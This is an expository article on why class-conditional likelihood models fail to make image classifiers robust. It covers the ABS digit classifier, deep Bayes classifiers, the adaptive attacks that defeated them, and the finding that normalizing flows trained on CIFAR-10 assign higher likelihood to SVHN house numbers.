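# Why class-conditional likelihoods fail to make generative image classifiers robust

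## How a generative classifier decides, and why robustness was expected

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most neural network classifiers are discriminative, meaning they directly model p(y|x), the probability of a class y given the image x. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the density of the image x given the class y. In effect, it contains one description of cat images and another of truck images, and it returns the class whose description fits best. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) traces the approach back to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis, published in 1936. The best-known early version, naive Bayes, treats pixels as independent of each other within a class. That assumption is badly wrong for photographs, and generative classifiers were a poor choice for them for a long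 time.

Around 2013, researchers found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image, often invisible to a person, could make an accurate neural network return the wrong label. This revived interest in generative classifiers, which seemed like a possible solution because of how they choose a label.

### From likelihoods to a label

Bayes' rule turns a model of images given classes into a probability for each class:

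p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

The sum runs over all classes y′, and p(y) is the prior, the share of all images that belong to class y. The denominator is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class scores highest. If the classes are also equally common, p(y) doesn't affect it either, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest p(x|y), the class-conditional likelihood. It has to compute this likelihood once per class, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, consider this a serious obstacle on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes.

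Image likelihoods are often too large or too small to compute with directly, so programs use their natural logarithms, measured in nats. To convert log-likelihoods to probabilities, a program subtracts the largest from each, exponentiates the differences, and divides each result by the sum of the results. The example below uses two invented images and three equally common classes.

| Class | Log-likelihood of image A | Log-likelihood of image B | Exponential of the gap to "cat" | Probability of the class, for A and for B |
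|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −7,450 | −9,450 | 1 | 87.6% |
| dog | −7,452 | −9,452 | 0.135 | 11.8% |
| truck | −7,455 | −9,455 | 0.007 | 0.6% |

Image B is less likely than image A by a factor of e to the power 2,000 under every class, yet the classifier gives both the same class probabilities. Only the differences between the classes' log-likelihoods affect these probabilities. The model also computes the overall level of the log-likelihoods, but it cancels in the division.

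In a discriminative network, the logits, which are the scores that go into the last step, have no agreed interpretation. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) point out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that each logit in a generative classifier is the log of the joint density of the image and the label, so its level can be used to judge whether the pair is plausible at all.

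### What the likelihood of an image measures

A density gives a probability only after integration over a region, much as population density gives a head count only after multiplication by an area. It can be larger than one: a variable spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 there. The colour values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a model could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing ever thinner and taller spikes of density on those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the usual remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. The average log-density of the noisy image then cannot exceed the log of the probability that the model gives to the original whole-number image, so the spikes bring no gain.

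When a model assigns an image a true probability, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would use to encode the image. Dividing by the number of colour values gives bits per dimension, and lower means more likely. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a model that treats all 256 levels as equally probable needs exactly 8 bits for each. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) reported 3.00 bits per dimension on such images, or 1,152 bytes for a picture that takes up 3,072 uncompressed. In the table above, image A has about 3.50 bits per dimension under "cat" and image B has 4.44.

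Most of the models in question learn by maximum likelihood: training adjusts the parameters so as to raise the average log-likelihood of the training images. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution of images to the model, defined as

KL(p_data ‖ p_model) = average over real images x of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)]

Training cannot change log p_data(x), so lowering the divergence is equivalent to raising the average log-likelihood. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and otherwise it is the average number of extra nats per image that result from using the model instead of the true distribution. It is not symmetric. Because the average runs over real images, the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to some real image, while density on images that never occur raises it only indirectly, by leaving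 less for the real ones. When Theis and his co-authors fitted a single Gaussian to data from several clusters, the maximum-likelihood fit covered all the data but also put a good deal of probability where there was no data.

Four families of model supply the likelihoods.

- An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, goes through the image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. The product of these predictions is the exact likelihood.
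- A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible network that maps an image to a vector with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Its likelihood is exact as well: the log-density of that vector plus a correction, the log-determinant of the network's Jacobian, for how far the network stretches or squeezes space around the image.
- A variational autoencoder pairs an encoder, which compresses the image into a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, so training raises a computable lower bound on it instead.
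- A diffusion model, also called a score-based model, learns to predict the noise that training has mixed into an image at many different strengths. Its prediction error, averaged with weights over the noise levels, is the diffusion loss, and under one particular choice of weights, the likelihood weighting, the negative of this loss bounds the log-likelihood from below, up to a constant.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, groups the first two as exact and the last two as approximate. The distinction affects how much compute classification takes. A diffusion model used as a classifier adds noise to the image, tries each class label, and returns the label with the smallest prediction error. Chen and her co-authors put the number of network evaluations needed for a reliable estimate at dozens to hundreds, whereas an autoregressive model needs one pass per class.

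The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all the pixels are pure black or white. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs, dogs and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of house numbers in the same 32-by-32 format, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 can score them without any change.

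### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change, bounded in size, that an attacker chooses in order to make a classifier err. The two most common measures of its size are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each value. A bound of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps in one colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, or a little over 2 steps in all 3,072 of them.

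A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is the easiest place to see why such small changes are enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that if the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times n times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight, though a person can barely see the changes. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The same method, applied to the gradient of a neural network's training loss, made one discriminative network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

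Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack of stated type and size. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites 88.79% for the best defended digit classifier of the time, which was trained on perturbed images, a defence called adversarial training. That figure is for an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Schott's group found the same classifier about as easy to fool as an undefended one when they measured perturbations by ℓ2, so robust accuracy under one bound is a poor guide to robustness under another. Measured robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it.

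For that reason the choice of attack matters as much as the number. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Many defences had looked strong only because they scrambled the gradients that standard attacks follow. Adversarial images still existed, and an attacker who understood the defence could find them another way, for instance with a different loss function.

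Generative classifiers also allow a defence called a likelihood detector, which rejects any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, credit the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma set the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations below the average log-likelihood of the training images, choosing that number so that the detector rejects 5% of clean training images. One version of their detector uses p(x), the density summed over all classes, and another uses the joint density of the image and the predicted label. With a threshold of −9,000 nats, for example, either version would accept image A from the table and reject image B, although the two images have identical class probabilities. An attack on such a system counts as adaptive only if it takes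 the detector into account, by seeking an altered image that is both misclassified and likely enough to be accepted.

### The whole-image argument

Discriminative training rewards a network only for getting the label right, so the network can rely on a few features of the image if they predict the label well. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that once such a shortcut fits most training images, the loss on them flattens out and leaves little signal to teach the network anything more. An attacker who finds these features can then alter them without changing the rest of the image.

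A model of p(x|y) can't ignore part of the image in this way, because every pixel contributes to the likelihood and neglecting some of them raises the training loss. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) write in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that such models "cannot discard any information in the input", which might make them harder to fool. Schott and his co-authors give the example of a model that has learned what buses look like and can therefore check whether an image contains actual bus features. To make such a model classify a cat as a dog, an attacker would have to make the entire image more probable as a dog than as a cat, even though a small perturbation leaves the cat's ears, fur and outline in place.

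The argument for robustness depends mainly on its last step. The label is determined by the difference between two log-likelihoods, and a model could account for every pixel while that difference came from only a few of them. Li, Kumar and Pathak concede that learning all the features does not mean using them equally in classification.

Their experiments support the claim about shortcuts. On Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph usually but not always matches the kind of bird, their diffusion classifier got 79.4% of images right in its worst group, compared with 32.9% for the best discriminative method. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, the margin was much smaller, 69.4% against 68.9%. Both tests use naturally misleading images with no attacker, and robustness to such images does not guarantee robustness to attacks.

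### The off-manifold argument

The other argument concerns the level of the likelihood. In the space of all possible arrays of pixel values, almost every array looks like static. Natural images occupy a thin region called the data manifold, and training examples come only from there. Suppose an adversarial perturbation works by pushing an image slightly off the manifold, where the classifier's output is arbitrary. A good density model should give such an image a low likelihood, so a detector that flags low-likelihood images would catch it.

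Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued in *PixelDefend* that adversarial images lie mainly where the training distribution has low probability. Adversarial images that fool one network often fool others with a different design, which suggests that the problem is partly where the images lie and not only the quirks of one network. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score images altered, by at most 8 steps per colour value, to fool a separate classifier. The likelihoods fell systematically. They also fell for images with random noise of the same size, which reduced the classifier's accuracy far less, so the drop was a sign of disturbance in general. The attacks were also designed only to fool the classifier, not to keep the likelihood high.

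Class-conditional models appeared to strengthen the case for robustness. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reason that if a classifier labels an altered cat image "dog", then either the image really is ambiguous or, under a perfect model, its joint density with "dog" will be abnormally low. Fetaya and colleagues add that the likelihood under a class must fall towards the boundary with the next class, or the model would not classify well, so an accurate model might make it possible to detect images that have crossed the boundary. These arguments assume that adversarial images lie off the manifold and that the model's density is low wherever real images are absent. Gilmer and colleagues had disputed the first assumption in 2018 with an artificial example made of concentric spheres.

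In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors considered whether generative training might teach a model to tell real inputs from fake ones and be confident only about the real ones. They tested the idea on a generative model of MNIST digits that had a 0.88% error rate on clean images. Under perturbations of up to 0.25 per pixel, its error rate rose to 97.5%. They concluded that being generative does not by itself make a model robust, but left open whether another form of generative training could help. Schott's group gave that possibility support in 2018 by building digit classifiers that withstood a wide range of attacks.

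## Handwritten digits: class-conditional models that resisted attack

Schott and colleagues called their digit classifier Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) because it recognises a digit by reconstructing it. They trained ten variational autoencoders on MNIST, one for each digit, using only images of that digit. Each autoencoder's decoder turns a code of eight numbers into an image. ABS chooses the digit whose decoder comes closest to reproducing the input image.

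The encoder, which would normally find the code for an image, is itself a neural network that an attacker could fool, so ABS uses it only during training. To classify an image x, ABS does the following:

1. For each digit y, it tries 8,000 random codes z and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It records the final score, ℓ_y(x), as its estimate of the log-likelihood of the image under digit y.
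4. It converts the ten scores into probabilities.

The score in the first three steps is

ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − KL(z) ] + C

G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for digit y produces from code z, and ‖G_y(z) − x‖ is its ℓ2 distance from the image x. The model treats each pixel as the decoder's value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². KL(z) is a penalty that grows as the code moves away from the centre of the code space, and C is a constant.

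In the last step, ABS departs slightly from Bayes' rule. It scales and exponentiates the scores, then adds a small constant η to each before dividing by the sum. Under the plain rule, an image that is very improbable under every class can still get a confident label. With η, such an image gets a probability of about 10% for each of the ten digits. To test this, Schott's group started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both gave that confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

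A variant called Binary ABS first sets every pixel to black or white, whichever is nearer. It also multiplies each digit's score by a learned factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy.

### A guaranteed minimum perturbation

Because the score depends on distance, it can change only gradually as the image changes, and this makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot alter the label. Let r be the distance from the image to the best drawing by the correct decoder, and d the distance to the nearest picture that a wrong decoder can draw. Suppose an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of ε. The correct decoder can still use its old code, so its drawing is at most r + ε away. The wrong decoder can't get closer than d − ε. If we leave out the penalties on the codes, the correct digit keeps the better score as long as r + ε is less than d − ε, which means

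ε < (d − r) / 2

If r = 2 and d = 5, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can make the model choose that wrong digit. The guarantee for an image is the smallest such value over the nine wrong digits. The full formula also includes the penalties, using the smallest possible penalty for the wrong digit and the actual one for the correct digit, which lowers the guarantee somewhat.

The guarantee averaged 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, 0.690 is a change of about 2.5% of the brightness range in each. Schott and colleagues compare this with 0.48, which Hein and Andriushchenko achieved in 2017 with a discriminative network of similar accuracy. The proof assumes that the search finds the wrong decoder's nearest picture. If the search missed a closer one, d and the guarantee would both be too large,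 but a large miss is unlikely with only eight numbers to search over.

### Results by type of attack

ABS has no simple gradient for an attacker to follow, since each prediction involves a search. Schott's group therefore used many attacks that work without one. Some estimated the gradient numerically, and others transferred perturbations from a different network. The Boundary Attack needs only the classifier's final label. The Pointwise Attack, which they designed, adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Another attack, which they designed specifically for ABS, repeatedly blends the image, 1% at a time, with the drawing of the most likely wrong digit.

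The table gives robust accuracy against the strongest attack found for each image. The brackets show the median size of the smallest perturbation that worked. The last column uses the ℓ0 measure, which counts the pixels the attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 up to 1.5 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | ℓ0 up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
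| Ordinary network, black-and-white input | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |

ABS clearly beat every other classifier under ℓ2, and both versions did so under ℓ0, but neither version was strong under all three norms. ABS got only 8% under ℓ∞, which is unsurprising for a model built on ℓ2 distance, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, more than three times the median that fooled ABS. Binary ABS did much better under ℓ∞, but rounding the pixels probably explains much of the improvement. The same rounding raised an ordinary network from 0% to 64%, because a change of 0.3 can't push a pure black or pure white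 pixel past the midpoint.

The perturbed images that fooled the ordinary network looked almost unchanged, while those that fooled ABS usually looked like something between two digits, so a person might hesitate over them.

### Deep Bayes classifiers

Around the same time, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma studied a broader family of models they called deep Bayes classifiers. These also use an autoencoder with a code z, but all classes share one autoencoder. The encoder proposes ten codes for each class, and the classifier averages the resulting likelihood estimates, adjusting each for how likely the encoder was to propose that code. This takes far less computation than the long search in ABS.

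"Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?" compares seven ways of factorising the joint density of the image x, the label y and the code z, to test whether the way a model connects these variables affects its robustness. In the models' names, G stands for generative and D for discriminative. F means that all three variables are directly connected, and B (bottleneck) means that x and y are connected only through the code. The last letter is the variable the factorisation starts from.

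The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient of the classifier's loss and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the bound. The table shows accuracy under this attack, with ℓ∞ bounds of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on a set of colour photographs.

| Name | Joint density | MNIST digits | Airplane or frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y given z) p(x given z, y) | 37.7% | 67.7% |
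| GFY | p(y) p(z given y) p(x given z, y) | 27.4% | 67.9% |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y given z) p(x given z) | 57.4% | 83.9% |
| GBY | p(y) p(z given y) p(x given z) | 35.9% | 67.3% |
| DFX | p(x) p(z given x) p(y given z, x) | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x given z) p(y given z, x) | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| DBX | p(x) p(z given x) p(y given z) | 18.3% | 4.2% |

All four generative models beat all three discriminative ones on both datasets, and GBZ did best. ABS has the same structure as GFY, the weakest of the generative models on digits.

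The photographs came from CIFAR-10, but the task used only two of its ten classes, airplanes and frogs. On all ten classes, the two fully connected generative models, GFZ and GFY, classified less than 50% of clean images correctly, which left little accuracy for an attack to reduce. On the two-class task, the four generative models reached 89% to 92%, compared with 95% to 96% for the discriminative ones. For ten-class CIFAR-10, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma trained deep Bayes classifiers to model the internal features of VGG16, a discriminative network, rather than the images themselves. These classifiers got about 90% of clean images right and were more robust than VGG16 alone.

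To check that the classifiers were not merely spoiling the attacker's gradients, they ran an attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. It was weaker than PGD, leaving GBZ at 79.0% accuracy on MNIST at a bound of 0.3, while PGD cut it to 29.7%. They concluded that spoiled gradients were probably not the explanation. They should have been more worried that PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, cut GBZ's accuracy to 27.4% at the 0.2 bound, compared with 57.4% under plain PGD. Plain PGD was therefore far from the worst case.

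### Detecting the attacks that succeeded

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma added a third detector to their two likelihood detectors, and it uses only the class probabilities. It averages the probabilities that the classifier gives to training images of the predicted class, then rejects an input if the classifier's probabilities for it are too far from that average in KL divergence. Its threshold follows the same 5% rule as the other two.

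On digits, the detector based on the joint density of image and label caught 52% to 69% of successful PGD attacks at a perturbation bound of 0.1, and more than 91% at 0.3. On airplanes and frogs at a bound of 0.1, it caught only 8% to 17%, not much more than its false-alarm rate, while the divergence detector caught 37% to 44%.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also tried an adaptive attack that was penalized for being detected. Against GBZ on digits, with a perturbation bound of 0.2, the attack without the penalty reduced accuracy to 35.5%, and the detector flagged 90.7% of its successes. With the heaviest penalty, the detector flagged only 11.5%, but accuracy rose to 90.5%, so the attack could fool the classifier or evade the detector, but not both at once. On photographs it came much closer to doing both, with GBY's accuracy at about 30% and the detection rate at about 1%. The researchers suspected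 that the attack had found a "hole", a region where the model's density is high although no real images lie there.

### Later attacks on both models

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-tested a series of published defences, soon overturned the deep Bayes results. It examined the source code for GBZ and found that each class score combined four terms. One measured how well the decoder reconstructed the image, another measured how well a small network predicted the label from the latent code, and the remaining two measured how probable the latent code was. Only the label term varied much between classes, so although the model accounted for every pixel, how well it did so had almost no influence on which class won.

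Attacking the label term alone was therefore enough to defeat the classifier. PGD, averaged over 100 random codes so that no single draw decided the result, cut accuracy below 5% on MNIST at a bound of 0.3 and on ten-class CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifier's randomness had complicated the earlier tests because, with only ten codes per class, it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered digits by chance.

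The divergence detector failed as well. For CIFAR-10, the attack altered an image until its VGG16 features matched those of a real image from another class. The classifier and its detector receive only these features, so any statistic they compute looks normal, and the attack worked every time. On MNIST it succeeded 90% of the time, and 100% of the time when the random draws were fixed.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves open whether such attacks would work on ABS. ABS has no direct counterpart to the weakness the paper found in GBZ, because it has no separate network that predicts the label. Its score consists of the squared distance and the penalty on the code.

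Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, attacked the search that ABS uses to find its codes. An attacker needs to know how the best code changes when the image changes, but differentiating through hundreds of search steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unreliable. Their attack finds the best code, takes five steps away from it and five steps back, and differentiates only through the steps back, which gives a usable gradient with much less computation.

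Chen, Xie and Zhu tested the new attack on their own version of ABS, which only had to tell 3s from 5s, using 100 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. With eight-number codes, the new attack needed an average ℓ2 distance of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for the attack that Schott's group had designed for ABS. On a 0-to-1 scale, these distances are about 2.4 and 3.1. The original tests, which combined many attacks, had found a median of 2.3 with ten classes. The set-ups are too different to compare directly, but the new result mainly shows that the ABS-specific attack was weak, and gives little reason to think that the original ℓ2 results were badly inflated. Chen, Xie and Zhu judged ABS about as robust as adversarial training.

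The ℓ0 results fared worse. *Sparse-RS* (2020) introduced a random search that turns a set of pixels fully black or white and keeps swapping some of them for others when that helps. With 12 pixels and 10,000 queries per attempt, it reduced accuracy on 100 test digits to 45% for ABS and 49% for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues had reported 78% and 82%. *Sparse-RS* lists lower starting figures, 69% and 77%, but the drop is large either way. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) also cites the fall from 78% to 45% for ABS.

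Other methods had narrowed the gap by then. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained discriminative networks on several kinds of perturbation at once, and they kept 72% to 74% accuracy under the Boundary Attack. It lists 83% for ABS and 91% for Binary ABS, but treats these as upper bounds because it copied them from the original tests instead of running its own. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) classified each digit many times from random subsets of its pixels and took a vote. The median attack on that classifier had to change 31 pixels, compared with 22 for ABS and 36 for Binary ABS. All three medians come from the Pointwise Attack. The random search later proved much stronger than that attack, so the medians probably overstate the robustness of all three classifiers.

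### Why digits suit the method

When a class-conditional model uses Gaussian pixel noise, comparing likelihoods mostly means comparing squared distances between images. This works well on MNIST because the digits are centred and nearly every pixel is either ink or blank. The squared distance between two images is therefore roughly the number of pixels where only one of them has ink. To turn a 4 into a 9, an attacker has to close the gap at the top, which takes a visible amount of ink.

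The nearest-neighbour classifier in the first table supports this explanation. It learns nothing and only finds the closest training image, but it was 96.9% accurate on clean digits and 53% accurate under ℓ2 attack, where it outperformed the adversarially trained network. Some of ABS's robustness therefore comes from the dataset and the distance measure rather than from modelling how people write digits.

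In a photograph, a change in lighting or a small shift of the camera can alter nearly every pixel without changing the object. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggested that their detection rates on airplanes and frogs were low partly because squared pixel error is a poor fit for natural images. Fetaya and colleagues, who also trained robust flow-based classifiers on plain MNIST, later placed digits on photographic backgrounds to study how such irrelevant variation affects a class-conditional model.

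The short codes also help. A decoder trained only on 3s can't draw a convincing 5 from just eight numbers. When Chen, Xie and Zhu lengthened the codes from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the average distance needed to fool ABS fell from 4.85 to 4.14 and then 3.90. With 32 numbers, the decoder trained on one digit could reproduce altered images of another digit. Chen, Xie and Zhu also tried restricting the search to codes that are common in training, but this didn't significantly improve robustness. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma saw a similar but weaker trend in GBY when they varied the code length from 16 to 128, and no clear trend in GBZ.

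Short codes also make the search in ABS practical. It starts from 8,000 random points, as many as in a grid with about three positions along each of eight axes. A grid that coarse over 64 axes would need more than 10^30 points.

Photographs need longer codes and a better measure of similarity than squared distance. A preliminary version of ABS reached only 54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, though Schott and colleagues expected that better generative models, such as normalizing flows, could improve on their result. A class-conditional PixelCNN++, a much deeper autoregressive model, reached 72.4% in tests by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, while the discriminative VGG16 reached 93.59%.

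## House numbers that score higher than the training photographs

A likelihood detector rejects unlikely inputs, so it works only if the model gives higher likelihoods to images like its training data than to other images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ordinary datasets, with no attacker involved. They trained the normalizing flow Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

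The same thing happened when Glow was trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey-scale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The model gave MNIST's handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing. The table shows the average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
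| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| A single value repeated everywhere | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random values | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 colour values, or about 3,300 bits per image. An ideal compressor built on this model would need about 1,330 bytes for an average test photograph and 917 for an average house number. Histograms of individual scores show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images can't explain the gap.

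Training did teach the model something about images. It needs 15.773 bits for each random value, almost twice the 8 bits that a model with no knowledge of images would need, so a detector would easily reject static, as the off-manifold argument predicts. The model also fits house numbers less well than a Glow trained on SVHN, which needs only 2.057 bits. But that difference, 0.332 bits, is less than a third of the gap between the two datasets. The model was not unusually weak either. Nalisnick's group shrank Glow to fit on one graphics processor, which made it about 0.11 bits worse than the published version.

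### Other datasets and other models

Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the portraits. Glow trained on ImageNet gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than the ImageNet images, and gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones.

The reversal disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, and Glow trained on MNIST gave images of clothing lower likelihoods than digits. A likelihood detector would have worked well in both cases, so a researcher who tested only those pairs could easily have concluded that the method was sound.

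Nalisnick's group saw the same reversal in RealNVP, an earlier flow, and in two models that are not flows, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. The PixelCNN's likelihood is exact, so neither the invertibility of flows nor approximation error can be the whole cause.

Better models have not removed the effect. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested flow-matching models, a recent kind of flow that gradually turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity field. Their CIFAR-10 model still gave the house number the higher likelihood in about nine out of ten random pairs of a house number and a test photograph.

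### The latent term and the volume term

A flow's log-likelihood has two parts, so Nalisnick and colleagues looked at which one favoured the house numbers:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f(x) is the latent vector of image x, and p_z is a Gaussian. The latent term, log p_z(f(x)), is high when the vector is close to the centre of the Gaussian. The volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|, is high when the network stretches the space around the image, because a small region of images then maps to a large region of latent space and receives more of the Gaussian's probability.

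In ordinary Glow, the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher for SVHN, which more than offset this difference.

That made the volume term a likely cause, and there was also a theoretical reason to distrust it. Maximising it rewards a network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input, which many standard training methods penalise. Glow's published code limits this effect by letting its coupling layers shrink space but never stretch it, but this did not fix the reversal either.

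To test the volume term directly, Nalisnick's group built a constant-volume version of Glow. In each layer of ordinary Glow, a small network uses half of the values to calculate a scale and a shift for the other half. The constant-volume version drops the scale but keeps the shift. It also keeps Glow's 1×1 convolutions, which mix the colour channels at each pixel, because how much they stretch space depends only on their weights. The volume term is then the same for every image, so only the latent term can affect the ranking.

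SVHN still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images in the constant-volume version of Glow. The latent term had been slightly higher for the photographs in ordinary Glow, but in this version it was higher for the house numbers. How a flow divides its likelihood between the latent and volume terms therefore depends on its design, and it would be wrong to blame the volume term for SVHN's higher scores.

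### Estimating the gap from the data's variance

A constant-volume flow is also simple enough to analyse. Let p* be the training distribution, q another distribution and p the model. The other distribution scores higher when

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] > 0

where E_q and E_p* are averages over images from q and p*. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated this difference in five steps.

1. Approximate log p(x) near a fixed image x₀ by a quadratic: log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀). The vector g holds the first derivatives of log p at x₀, and the matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe how the log-density curves.
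2. Average the quadratic over q and over p*, then subtract. The constant log p(x₀) cancels, which leaves gᵀ(μ_q − μ_p*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]. The μ's are the mean images, the Σ's are the covariance matrices around x₀, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
3. Assume that the two distributions have the same mean image, and choose it as x₀. The part with g disappears, and only ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)] remains.
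4. Work out H for the constant-volume flow. The volume term is the same for every image, so its second derivatives are zero. The latent term is −‖f(x)‖²/2σ² plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Its second derivative for a value in colour channel c comes out as −α_c²/σ², where α_c depends only on the weights of the convolutions: it is the product, over all layers, of the sum of the weights in row c.
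5. Assume that colour values vary independently of each other, so that both covariance matrices are diagonal. The trace then needs only the variance of each value.

The result is

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ −(1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_c(q) − V_c(p*))

where V_c is the variance of channel c, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with colour values running from 0 to 1. For the three channels, V_c is 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in CIFAR-10. Putting these in gives

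−(1/2σ²) [α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]
= (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

The weights enter the estimate only as squares, so it is positive unless all three α's are zero. SVHN should therefore score higher than CIFAR-10. Replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave distribution, such as a Laplace or logistic, doesn't change the sign.

This would account for several other observations. Nalisnick's group averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different starting weights, hoping that the models' errors would cancel out, but the gap hardly changed. The gap also persisted from the beginning of training to the end, so stopping early would not have helped. Both results are expected if the sign of the gap is the same for all weights. The formula also explains the asymmetry. Training affects only the α's, so a constant-volume Glow trained on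 SVHN should also rank house numbers above photographs, which is the ranking a detector needs in that case.

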